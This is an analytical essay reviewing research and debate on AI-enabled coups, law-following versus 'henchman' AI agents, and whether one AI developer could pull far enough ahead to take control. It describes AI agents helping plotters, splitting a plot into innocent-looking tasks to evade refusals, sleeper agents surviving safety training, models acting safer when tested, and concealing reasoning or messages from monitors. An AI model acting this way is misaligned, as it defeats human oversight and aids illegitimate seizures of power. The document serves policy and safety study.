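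This helps with some of the earlier disputes. A critic who says that tyranny calls for political remedies and a researcher who fears AI-enabled coups could support many of the same reforms. The reforms would also be less likely to start a scramble for power, since increasing a regulator's funding does not imply that the winner will rule the world.

But the position relies on the slowness of people and organisations, and some of that slowness also restrains rulers. An official who takes months to approve a drug may follow similar procedures to one who delays an illegal order, so a government that uses AI to remove the first delay could unintentionally remove the second. Reformers who want faster institutions therefore need to decide which human approvals exist only because the work used to be slow and which let somebody refuse.

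The category also still matters when people have to choose what to work on first. Institutional reform takes years, and a reformer who expects capable AI to stay widely available has little reason to prioritize secret loyalties or exclusive access. Someone who thinks a small group could take permanent control within a few years would start with the AI companies and the armed forces, and would want developers' safety frameworks to include power grabs among the dangers that trigger safeguards.

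## Whether a fully aligned AI would refuse to help

Some critics think the danger from obedient AI comes from treating intent alignment, which makes an AI do what its operators want, as enough. They argue that a value-aligned system would refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers and officials sometimes have, and so would one that put the law above its orders. On this view, a company that builds AI willing to overthrow a constitution has not finished aligning it.

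If aligned AI refused to help with plots to seize power, it could take over the work of soldiers and officials without removing the check that their reluctance provides. But a thousand copies of one AI model would give far less protection than a thousand people, because an order that persuades one copy will probably persuade them all. Suppose a plot needs a thousand soldiers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If the soldiers are replaced by copies of a model that all respond alike, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of getting past every copy. A plotter with a private copy could also test different wordings beforehand, which would be very dangerous to do with a human officer who might report the plot.

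Human soldiers don't decide independently either, since they watch what their colleagues do. The similarity between copies can also help those defending against a coup, because if a model reliably refused to take part, nobody in an army of its copies would join. The outcome depends on whether developers can make a model refuse reliably, and on who can change that model.

### Loyal agents that obey the law

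The most developed version of the proposal relies on law instead of morality. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) start with a loyal AI agent, which consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for the principal's benefit. A law-following AI refuses to break the law, even when an instruction or a convenient shortcut would require it. An "AI henchman" breaks the law if it expects its principal to gain. A henchman may still obey the law most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

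AI henchmen could be better accomplices than people. They would have no reason to testify against their principal in return for a lighter sentence, and the principal could erase their memories. They might also conceal a crime from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it.

Law has several advantages over values as a target for alignment. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that other moral principles lack. Laws also come from a small number of recognised sources, they are usually more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disagreements about them. Using law as the target partly answers Gabriel's worry that somebody has to choose an AI system's values, because in a democracy the legislature has already chosen the laws.

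The idea also fits the way the law treats human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues, who observe that agency law assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from employees' crimes while other people bore the harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers do not need to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can already read statutes and court judgments. The workshop report describes rapid progress on legal tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Difficulties remain because even briefs from the largest law firms often contain errors, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their published opinions. Exams also test only whether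 a model can recognise an illegal act, which a henchman would also need to do to avoid getting caught.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on civil wrongs, and they don't call for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest when AI exercises government power. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives AI agents any power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

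### An unlawful order

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls but would do much better against Stephens's running mate. Palmer's AI advisers can send orders straight down the military chain of command, a feature meant for emergencies. Palmer secretly uses one of these advisers to order a team of AI cyber operations agents to assassinate Stephens.

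The order is illegal because carrying it out would be murder under military law and an attack on a civilian under the laws of war. But Palmer might not face prosecution. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority, and dissenting justices warned that this immunity could cover orders to the armed forces. Other lawyers strongly dispute that reading. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the reading could embolden a president even if the courts later rejected it.

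An AI henchman obeys the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble, so it could lose that reason if its principal were a president with immunity. A law-following agent would still refuse the president's unlawful order, because whether an order is lawful does not depend on whether anyone can punish the president for giving it.

Human officials have reasons to refuse, including the fear of prison. Replacing these officials with AI can also leave victims without a remedy. In another example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a legal person. The state may have immunity, and the prison staff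 are not liable because the AI deceived them. Few participants at the workshop disputed that the threat of legal liability would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials, so O'Keefe and colleagues want a safeguard that works before the harm occurs.

A careful plotter would avoid giving obviously unlawful orders. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that individually safe answers can reveal harmful information when combined. A plotter could split up a coup in the same way, asking one agent to list the guards' working hours for a payroll review, another to test the emergency broadcasting system, and a third to move vehicles for an exercise. A law-following agent might refuse all three tasks if it knew their purpose, but each looks lawful by itself. Human conspirators already give subordinates partial information, but an AI agent that sees only its own task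 and keeps no memory of earlier ones may be especially easy to use this way.

### A disputed order

Suppose a president orders soldiers to seize ballot boxes under an emergency statute that no court has interpreted. The president's lawyers say the order is legal, the opposition says it is a coup, and the AI agents running the army's transport have an hour to decide whether to help carry it out.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide whether an act is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a wildly unorthodox conclusion, and many agents acting on that conclusion could destabilise the legal system. Or it could predict how a court would rule. That prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so the agent must not conclude that an act is legal because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue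 a pardon.

Predicting how courts would rule leaves a gap in the cases that matter most for coups, because many of the rules that bind a president are unlikely ever to come before a court. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates it to the attorney general, who delegates it to a legal office in the Department of Justice. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require government AI to reject such an interpretation. If Congress could not, a president who wanted to seize ballot boxes would need only a signed legal opinion for the AI agents to accept the order as lawful.

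Giving courts the final word is also dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent in the country behaves. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges from around the country hear these disputes first. A panel would be harder to capture than one judge but slower to convene, and Singh's account of coups suggests that the first few hours are often decisive.

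An agent also has to decide how sure it must be before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it should sometimes run a legal risk but don't say how much. One possible rule weighs the two mistakes it could make. Let *p* be the probability that an order is illegal, *H* the harm from obeying an illegal order, and *C* the cost of refusing a legal one. The agent should refuse if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if

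*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If wrongly obeying would be 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the agent should refuse any order with more than a 1 per cent chance of being illegal. That threshold would suit an order to arrest the leader of the opposition, which can usually wait a day. An order to shoot down an approaching missile cannot wait, so wrongly refusing it could be just as bad as wrongly obeying it. In that case, the agent should obey unless the order is more likely than not to be illegal. A usurper would therefore try to make every order look like an emergency.

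### A ruler who changes the law first

Law-following AI gives less protection against an executive coup, in which an elected leader dismantles checks from inside the system. Suppose a governing party uses its majority to enlarge the constitutional court, fills the new seats with loyalists, and then abolishes term limits with the court's approval. If every step follows the proper procedure, a law-following AI has no reason to refuse and would draft the bills.

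A law-following agent would still block some illegal ways of gaining power. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that henchmen might bribe or threaten legislators, judges and jurors, and fabricate or destroy evidence. If the agent refused to do this, the leader would have to win legislators' votes and persuade judges legitimately. A constitution that is hard to amend would also protect people better than ordinary statutes, because the agent would refuse to carry out a statute that clearly violated the constitution. But this protection would last only until the leader amended the constitution or appointed judges who read it differently.

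Developers could have the AI follow the law as it stood on a particular date and reject later changes. But then no future legislature could reform the law either, which would lock in one generation's choices much as an immortal dictator might. As a compromise, developers could freeze only a few rules, such as the requirement to hold elections, but someone would still have to choose those rules and decide what counted as an election.

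Law-following may offer almost no protection in a country that is already an autocracy. O'Keefe and colleagues end by citing Thomas Paine's remark that "in absolute governments the King is law". An AI that followed the law under such a government would obey the king. In less extreme autocracies, a law-following AI could still do harm by strictly enforcing unjust laws that human officials now quietly ignore. The argument from legitimacy also fails in autocracies, because it depends on citizens having had a say in making the laws.

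Even good laws can be a poor guide for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. Many areas of law also depend on concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI. Of these two problems, scale matters more in the case of a usurper, who might use AI officials to enforce every minor regulation against an opponent without clearly breaking any law. The workshop report similarly warns that automatic enforcement could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended.

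An AI with good values might be better at noticing where a series of lawful steps was leading than one that only checks each step against the law. Some workshop participants suggested a compromise: giving AI agents a fiduciary duty to the general public or even to the constitution, like a trustee's duty to act for the beneficiaries. An agent with this duty could object to a lawful plan to end free elections. But the broader the duty, the more the agent has to rely on its own judgement, and the more power goes to whoever trained that judgement.

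### Who chooses the rules and who can remove them

The main weakness of all these proposals is that the people they are meant to restrain may control the AI. Aligning an AI to the law limits their choice of what it is aligned to, since a company cannot write its own criminal code. But someone still has to decide which laws the AI follows, how strictly it follows them, and whether it interprets them by their wording or their purpose.

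People who control AIs also have reasons to prefer obedient ones. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every legal constraint on an agent as "a tax on the principal's goals". Most people would be horrified if their AI seriously hurt someone on their behalf, but many might not mind if it cut a few corners. Developers would then earn more from AIs willing to break the law for their users, unless the law prevented it. Governments face a similar temptation because they may fear that rivals will adopt AI more quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the risk of slowing government adoption perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal.

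A controller who owns a law-abiding model can also try to retrain it. Großmann cites Dev and colleagues' finding that removing the safety training from models with published weights is easier than giving those models greater biological capabilities. A head of state with access to a model's weights and a few cooperative engineers might be able to do something similar.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want legal requirements instead of voluntary restraint. Anyone deploying an agent in a sensitive government role would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. Courts could cancel official decisions made by henchmen. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked proof that they follow the law, and AI chips might run only certified agents. A retrained model would lose its certificate and stop working on those chips.

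Certification would work well against a criminal gang or a rogue official. It would work less well against a head of state who could appoint the head of the certifying body, or a chief executive whose company made both the model and the tests. Having several independent certifiers, each able to withhold approval, would make capture harder but would also slow routine updates, and in a crisis a government would be tempted to suspend the arrangement.

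In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI told to follow any legal instruction helps build hidden loyalties into the next generation because no law forbids it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether even developing or possessing AI henchmen should be illegal. If it were, a law-following AI doing AI research would refuse to build them. A chief executive who wanted henchmen would have to rely on human engineers again, and they could refuse or report the plan. Obedience to the law could then pass from one generation of AI to the next, just as a secret loyalty could. This safeguard would work only if the first generation really does follow the law and the ban exists before companies automate their research.

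### What developers do, and what tests can show

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to follow a written constitution. During an attempted coup, however, whoever controls the models might push hard for them to break these rules, and a model's answers in ordinary use are weak evidence that it would refuse.

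AI systems may be less likely to refuse when they work in groups. Großmann describes a study in which Shen and colleagues compared individual AI systems with organisations of several cooperating systems, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. The study did not establish that the individual models were perfectly aligned, and it examined business goals rather than coups. But a government would probably deploy agents in large teams, so testing one model alone could overstate how reliably a team would refuse.

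A model's behaviour may also depend on whether a situation looks like a test. Deckenbach and colleagues, whose work Großmann cites, trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. A good test of refusal would therefore need to look like real work. Testers could present the same plan openly, as a series of innocent-looking tasks, and as a national emergency, and vary whether the request comes from a stranger, a general or the developer. Requests from the developer matter most when testing for secret loyalty, but developers may be least willing to let outsiders run that version.

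Secret loyalties make testing harder still, because someone has deliberately built the system to pass the tests. Forethought considered existing sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour, easy to find. But Hubinger and colleagues found that such deceptive strategies could survive further safety training, including training on adversarial examples. A company that suspected a hidden loyalty could therefore not assume that ordinary safety training would remove it.

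Monitoring a model's reasoning can help reveal hidden misbehaviour, as Baker, Korbak and others have found, but training a model against the monitor can teach it to conceal its reasoning. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it, and Motwani and colleagues showed that agents can coordinate through concealed messages. Großmann draws on these findings to argue that no form of monitoring is reliable enough to guarantee safety, but a defender doesn't need a guarantee. If an audit had even a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret loyalty, many chief executives would hesitate to create one, since discovery could mean prison. Someone who expected to control the prosecutors within a year might still take the risk.

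### When a government contests a developer's limits

A dispute in 2026 showed that a government may object to a developer's limits. Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over how the military could use Claude, particularly for domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department wanted new contract wording that would have removed much of Anthropic's control over the military's use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards, arguing that AI was too powerful to supply without them. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how risks from concentrated power will appear in future.

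Each side had a reasonable argument. People don't usually want an aircraft maker to decide which missions an air force may fly, and an unelected company that could veto military decisions would hold a worrying amount of power. But an aircraft needs a pilot, who can refuse an illegal mission, whereas an AI system may also do the pilot's job. If the supplier gives up its limits and the system has none of its own, there may be nobody left who can refuse an illegal mission.

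Law-following AI could in principle resolve this conflict, since neither the company nor the department would decide what was permissible. But it would still face disputed orders like those discussed above, because lawyers disagree about how much domestic surveillance American law allows. It would also permit anything clearly legal, even if the developer considered it dangerous.

The dispute also shows why it matters whether a limit is set by contract, by the model's training or by law. A government can renegotiate a contract, threaten to cancel it or buy from a competitor. If the limit is trained into the model, the government must get someone to retrain it, which takes longer and involves more people. A law that applied to every supplier would be stronger than either, because a government could not escape it by changing suppliers. But the legislature would have to pass it, possibly against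 the wishes of the executive it was meant to restrain.

### Whether advisers would warn people in time

Aligned AI might help to protect people's influence without refusing anything. Davidson expects honest AI advisers to warn leaders before they lose control. One participant in an online debate with Kulveit argued that people will ask AI systems what different forms of government are likely to lead to, and will reject any that would leave humans with no power. People would only need to want to keep the power they have, not to be noble or to cooperate.

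In reply, Kulveit raised the question of who would be asking the AI. He imagined a citizen whose wise and honest AI confirms that people are losing influence and that only a massive reform of the government would help. The AI then offers advice on mental health instead, explaining that it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching.

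A serious problem with law-following AI is that a rule stopping a general's AI from joining a coup would also stop a citizen's AI from helping to organise an illegal strike. This may be an acceptable trade-off in a democracy, where citizens have legal ways to remove a government. Once a ruler has banned the opposition, the rule favours the ruler, because only the ruler can change the law. A government might also keep the most capable systems for itself and leave the public with weaker ones.

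The participant who trusted advisers accepted that people might seize power by making AI loyal to themselves and misleading everyone else, and that most people might lose their jobs. The participant claimed only that the powerful would not let themselves be disempowered, because they would ask for advice before their own institutions could deceive them. If this is right, good advisers reduce the risk that nobody ends up in charge but do little to prevent rule by a few.

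Another participant doubted even that, and described two rival teams of humans and AI. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Those in team B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. Team A wins because it has no such constraint, and its humans lose control even though their AI did exactly what they asked. The first participant answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for team B and let the humans decide later how to use the winnings. Keeping the humans alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes only about 1 per cent of global output.

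Much of this disagreement depends on whether human control sets a team back once or keeps slowing it down. Suppose the teams start with equal power and supervision makes team B grow 1 per cent less than team A every week. After a year, B has about 59 per cent of A's power, and the gap keeps widening. If B instead loses 10 per cent once, while it makes sure that its AI is trustworthy, it stays at 90 per cent of A's power. An AI that needs constant checking keeps slowing its team down. Fully solving alignment would reduce this to something like a single setback, so Kulveit's side has a stronger case if alignment remains imperfect, or if nobody can be sure that it has succeeded.

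Advice is therefore most useful to people who still have enough power to act on it. A legislature could pass a law if it learned in time that it was becoming irrelevant. But if a population learned the same thing only after AI had replaced its workers, soldiers and officials, it might understand its situation and still be unable to change it.

### Whether "suppose alignment is solved" makes sense

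In a November 2026 paper, Großmann challenges the assumption behind all of these arguments, claiming that alignment is not well defined, cannot be solved, and would not be enough.

The argument for the first claim begins with a hypothetical AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would have called this helpful at the time. If transformers later caused terrible harm, it would be odd to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Alignment must therefore refer to a target that people fix in advance, but human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time. AI can cause some of that change. If years of living with AI make people more willing to let it make decisions, it will have changed the standard by which they judge it. Others have proposed aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process.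 Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but thinks it only moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair.

The second claim is that alignment cannot be guaranteed. Agarwal (2026), whom Großmann cites, showed that checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. For systems able to run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every case. Testing cannot provide a guarantee either, because finitely many tests cannot cover an unlimited range of situations. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. But even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions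 of times.

The third claim is that individually aligned systems may still cause harm together. In one example, an AI system sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, and the system sends still more officers, even though the actual crime rate has not changed. De Marzo and colleagues similarly found that agents could collectively adopt the opposite of the position each followed when alone, because they tended to conform.

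If "solving alignment" means proving that a system will act on humanity's true values in every situation, Großmann gives good reasons to think that nobody could ever do it. It would then be pointless to ask what happens afterwards. But most arguments about power concentration need only the much weaker premise that AI will do what a particular controller wants reliably enough for that person to depend on it. People have built dictatorships with human officials and soldiers, who have never met a higher standard. Großmann also treats a limited version of the premise as coherent, since the paper's third claim starts by supposing that a system meets an agreed specification.

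Even the limited version can be ambiguous. Suppose a drunk president orders the AI to arrest the entire cabinet and would regret it in the morning. An AI that follows instructions would make the arrests, while one that serves the president's considered wishes would wait. If the AI is also persuasive enough to influence what the president will want tomorrow, it is hard to say whether the president or the AI is in charge. For ordinary orders, such as moving troops or copying files, the different meanings of "what the controller wants" usually agree. They differ in strange or extreme situations, which are likely to be more common for someone with absolute power and a superintelligent adviser.

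Großmann's results are a bigger problem for the hope that AI would refuse to help. A plotter needs AI to work only on a limited set of tasks for a limited time, and can rehearse those tasks in advance. This is close to the restricted case in which Großmann thinks alignment can succeed. A refusal has to hold for every wording, disguise and later attempt at retraining, which is the general guarantee Großmann considers out of reach. Rare failures would hurt plotters too, since one agent in a million could ruin a secret plot by reporting it, but they would matter much less to a ruler who already governed openly.

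## Whether one group could get far enough ahead, and whether anyone could stop it

AI is much less useful for seizing power if everyone else has AI that is just as good. Banks, armies and courts could use their own systems to find break-ins, expose forged orders and design defences. Scenarios of AI-enabled coups therefore usually assume that one company or government has a large lead, and that it can turn this lead into control of a country before anyone intervenes. Evidence from 2026 bears on both assumptions.

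### How a lead of a few months could grow

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Companies that close together can keep one another in check. Cotra argues that this could end once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in capability.

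She gives no figures, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI takes over its research, and its progress becomes ten times faster. Its rival continues at the usual pace until its own AI takes over three months later, then speeds up by the same factor. The table measures each company's progress in months of work at the usual pace, counting from the point where AI takes over the research.

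| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rival is never more than three months behind by the calendar, but at ten times the usual pace, those three months equal thirty months of ordinary progress. More generally, a lead of *L* months at *k* times the usual pace equals *kL* months of ordinary progress.

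Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) helps show how much that is. A common measure of an AI model is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need for them. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for the best closed models, which outsiders can't download. At that rate, it would grow about 44-fold in thirty months (2^(30/5.5)). If the rival's AI could do a job that takes a person 12 hours, the leader's could do one that takes about 13 working weeks.

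Cotra thinks a gap like this could leave everyone else dependent on the leader. Developers already use AI to find and repair software flaws that other AI could exploit, and she expects people to need similar protection against fraud, propaganda and armed drones. If one company's AI, such as Anthropic's Claude, were far better than the rest, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" to protect themselves from Claude. The company could sell its AI to the army and police while keeping it loyal to the chief executive, or it could sell nothing and use the AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

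This arithmetic leaves out ways for the rival to catch up. The rival could hire the leader's researchers, steal its model or learn from the answers given by the models the leader sells. The leader's pace could also fall as the easiest discoveries ran out, which would shrink the gap. At twice the usual pace instead of ten times, a three-month lead is worth only six months of progress at the usual pace.

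### How fast AI research is speeding up

The most detailed evidence on the current pace of AI progress concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that a small team spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees, and internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on the main measure, a combined benchmark score, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

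Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so a three-month lead would equal 3.3 to 8.7 months of progress at that earlier pace. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

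Outsiders cannot fully check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If they looked only at products, they might not notice the acceleration at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models are consistent with progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continuing at its old pace. The faster trend appears only when the graph includes models that Anthropic has not released. A company could therefore build a lead for some time before its customers or competitors noticed.

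Going from twice the usual pace to ten times would be a very large step. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains how much AI help even a doubling requires. AI models improve through more computing power and better methods. AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods, so these have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. In a simple model where the two matter equally, methods improve with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out, and Cotra guesses that researchers now have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

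Under the same model, if ordinary progress comes half from computing power and half from better methods, a tenfold pace would require methods to improve 19 times as fast and researchers to work 19², or about 360, times as fast. The figure would be higher if discoveries get harder. Millions of AI researchers might supply that much work, but they would all need computing power for their experiments. A model this simple may also fail at speeds so far from any observed. Cotra still takes the possibility of a tenfold pace seriously, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. She says naively extrapolating this compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

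Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in its own work, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, sees a roughly 31 per cent chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of its alert thresholds for AI research before the end of 2027. But in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

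DeepMind's two statements could both be true. Suppose writing code takes up a quarter of a research project. Even AI that wrote the code instantly would shorten the project by only a quarter. AI can be useful for one part of the work and still leave the overall pace almost unchanged until it can do the other parts too.

The two companies' findings are harder to reconcile with how close the companies have stayed. If Anthropic had worked at twice the old pace from October 2025, by June 2026 it would have gained eight months of ordinary progress on any rival that had not sped up. Yet Cotra wrote that month that the leaders were still close together. Perhaps Anthropic's pace rose gradually, or its lead was in unreleased models, or its rivals had sped up as well. The estimate of a doubled pace may also be too high, since it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

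Whether faster AI progress helps one company pull ahead depends partly on what causes it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several companies could build reasoning models once they knew the idea worked. If one company sped up by using AI to do its research, rivals would find that harder to copy, because they would first need AI that was nearly as good.

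### How far behind the followers are

Another measure of how long a lead lasts is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average lag and gets 4.4 months from its own analysis of METR's data. At the current rate of doubling in the length of tasks that models can do, a 4.4-month lag means the leading closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones.

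The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for a coup than most skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI estimated the gap as of October 2026. If the leaders were working at twice the old pace, that gap would equal about 13 months of ordinary progress. That lead would be enough for a plotter to find many flaws that defenders with open models had missed. But defenders can also buy closed models, so they would be that far behind only if a company refused to sell to them.

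All these lags compare models that companies have released. A company's private model may be months further ahead, and the company can run many more copies of it than any customer can. Selling a model also helps others copy it. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can learn from the public models on which the Pentagon's systems rely, without breaking into those systems. If a company stopped selling its best models, its rivals would lose that help, so the lags might grow when they mattered most.

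Current evidence suggests that the leaders are months ahead, and it does not show anyone pulling away. A second investigation at Anthropic would be the most informative test. If it found progress at four or five times the old pace, with AI doing most of the research, a three-month lead would equal 12 to 15 months of progress at the old pace, and Cotra's scenario would look much closer. It would be evidence against that scenario if the pace returned to 1.2 times the old one, or if AI did most of DeepMind's research for a year and overall progress still did not accelerate. Benchmarks alone may not settle the matter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Outsiders could learn as much from how long each company uses a model internally before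 selling it. If that period grew from weeks to a year, there would be reason to worry even if the public models still looked evenly matched.

### Whether capability gives control of a country

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US military company with attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, thinks the hard part of an AI takeover would be defeating an army, which much of the writing on the subject assumes a sufficiently capable AI could do. Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (October 2026) is about rogue AI, which could try to take power by force in three ways: seizing an army's weapons, building its own, or persuading or frightening the army into standing down.

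The amount and age of the military's equipment make the first way difficult. The United States has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Most of its thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces are guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The weapons would become vulnerable only if the military replaced them with technology that is still theoretical. Building a private arsenal would take factories, materials and time, and people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

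Some of these obstacles would also stop human plotters, but it depends on who they are.

| Obstacle for a rogue AI | Head of an AI company | Head of state or senior commander |
|---|---|---|
| It has to want power | Some people already do | Some people already do |
| Most weapons are offline and under guard | Still a serious obstacle | The guards already take orders from the government |
| Automating an army takes many years | Has to wait for the army to do it | Can order it openly, though buying weapons is still slow |
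| Building weapons takes factories and materials | Still a serious obstacle, and hard to hide | The state already has weapons |
| The army has to stand down | Has to deceive or threaten commanders | May have the authority to order it |
| People become warier with time | Applies if outsiders know what the company is doing | Applies less, because automation looks like ordinary policy |

Steckler's case therefore applies well to a company head but poorly to a president. It fits nonplus's estimate, in which routes involving only a company head made up about a third of the risk. A president would still need helicopter and tank crews to obey, and they could refuse an illegal order. Besides protecting weapons from hackers, these crews protect the country from a president who gives such orders, at least while the army still needs them.

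Steckler acknowledges that each obstacle could be overcome, but argues that overcoming all of them is unlikely. If a takeover had to overcome five independent obstacles, with a 50 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If holding office removed two of the obstacles, the chance would rise to 12.5 per cent. The obstacles may also not be independent. A war with another great power could lead a country to automate its army quickly, buy from a single supplier and give its leader emergency powers, all at the same time.

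Other critics doubt that even overwhelming technology would give a group control. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* questions the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that artificial general intelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and could overthrow the US government. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that American air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Bombing another country is a poor model for seizing one's own, because a usurper wants the ministries and power stations intact, but both require compliance from people on the ground, which better targeting does not secure.

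Steckler's evidence concerns force, so it has little bearing on an executive coup, where the obstacles are judges, officials and voters. A lead in AI is also useful much sooner in such a coup than in a takeover by force, because current AI can already help with the legal work.

### How automated armed forces are

Armed forces are still far from being able to operate without people. According to Steckler, the American drones that use AI today mostly have human pilots, and their AI is specialised software, not a general-purpose model. Small drones need somebody to switch them on, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. A coup that used these drones would need pilots, launch crews and mechanics, any of whom could refuse to take part or reveal the plot.

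The US military has also been slow to adopt technology that already worked. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Nuclear weapons may stay under human control longer than most other weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. That agreement does not cover drones or police robots, which would be more useful in a coup.

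Competition could push armies to automate faster. Paul Scharre, who headed the group that drafted the Pentagon's original rules for autonomous weapons, argues in an interview introduced by Rodriguez that armies don't necessarily want to remove humans from decisions, but the pressure of war may push them to. He sees this process ending in a "battlefield singularity", in which fighting becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow. His warning is about a machine starting a war by mistake, but people would also have no time to refuse orders in a force that fights too fast for them to intervene.

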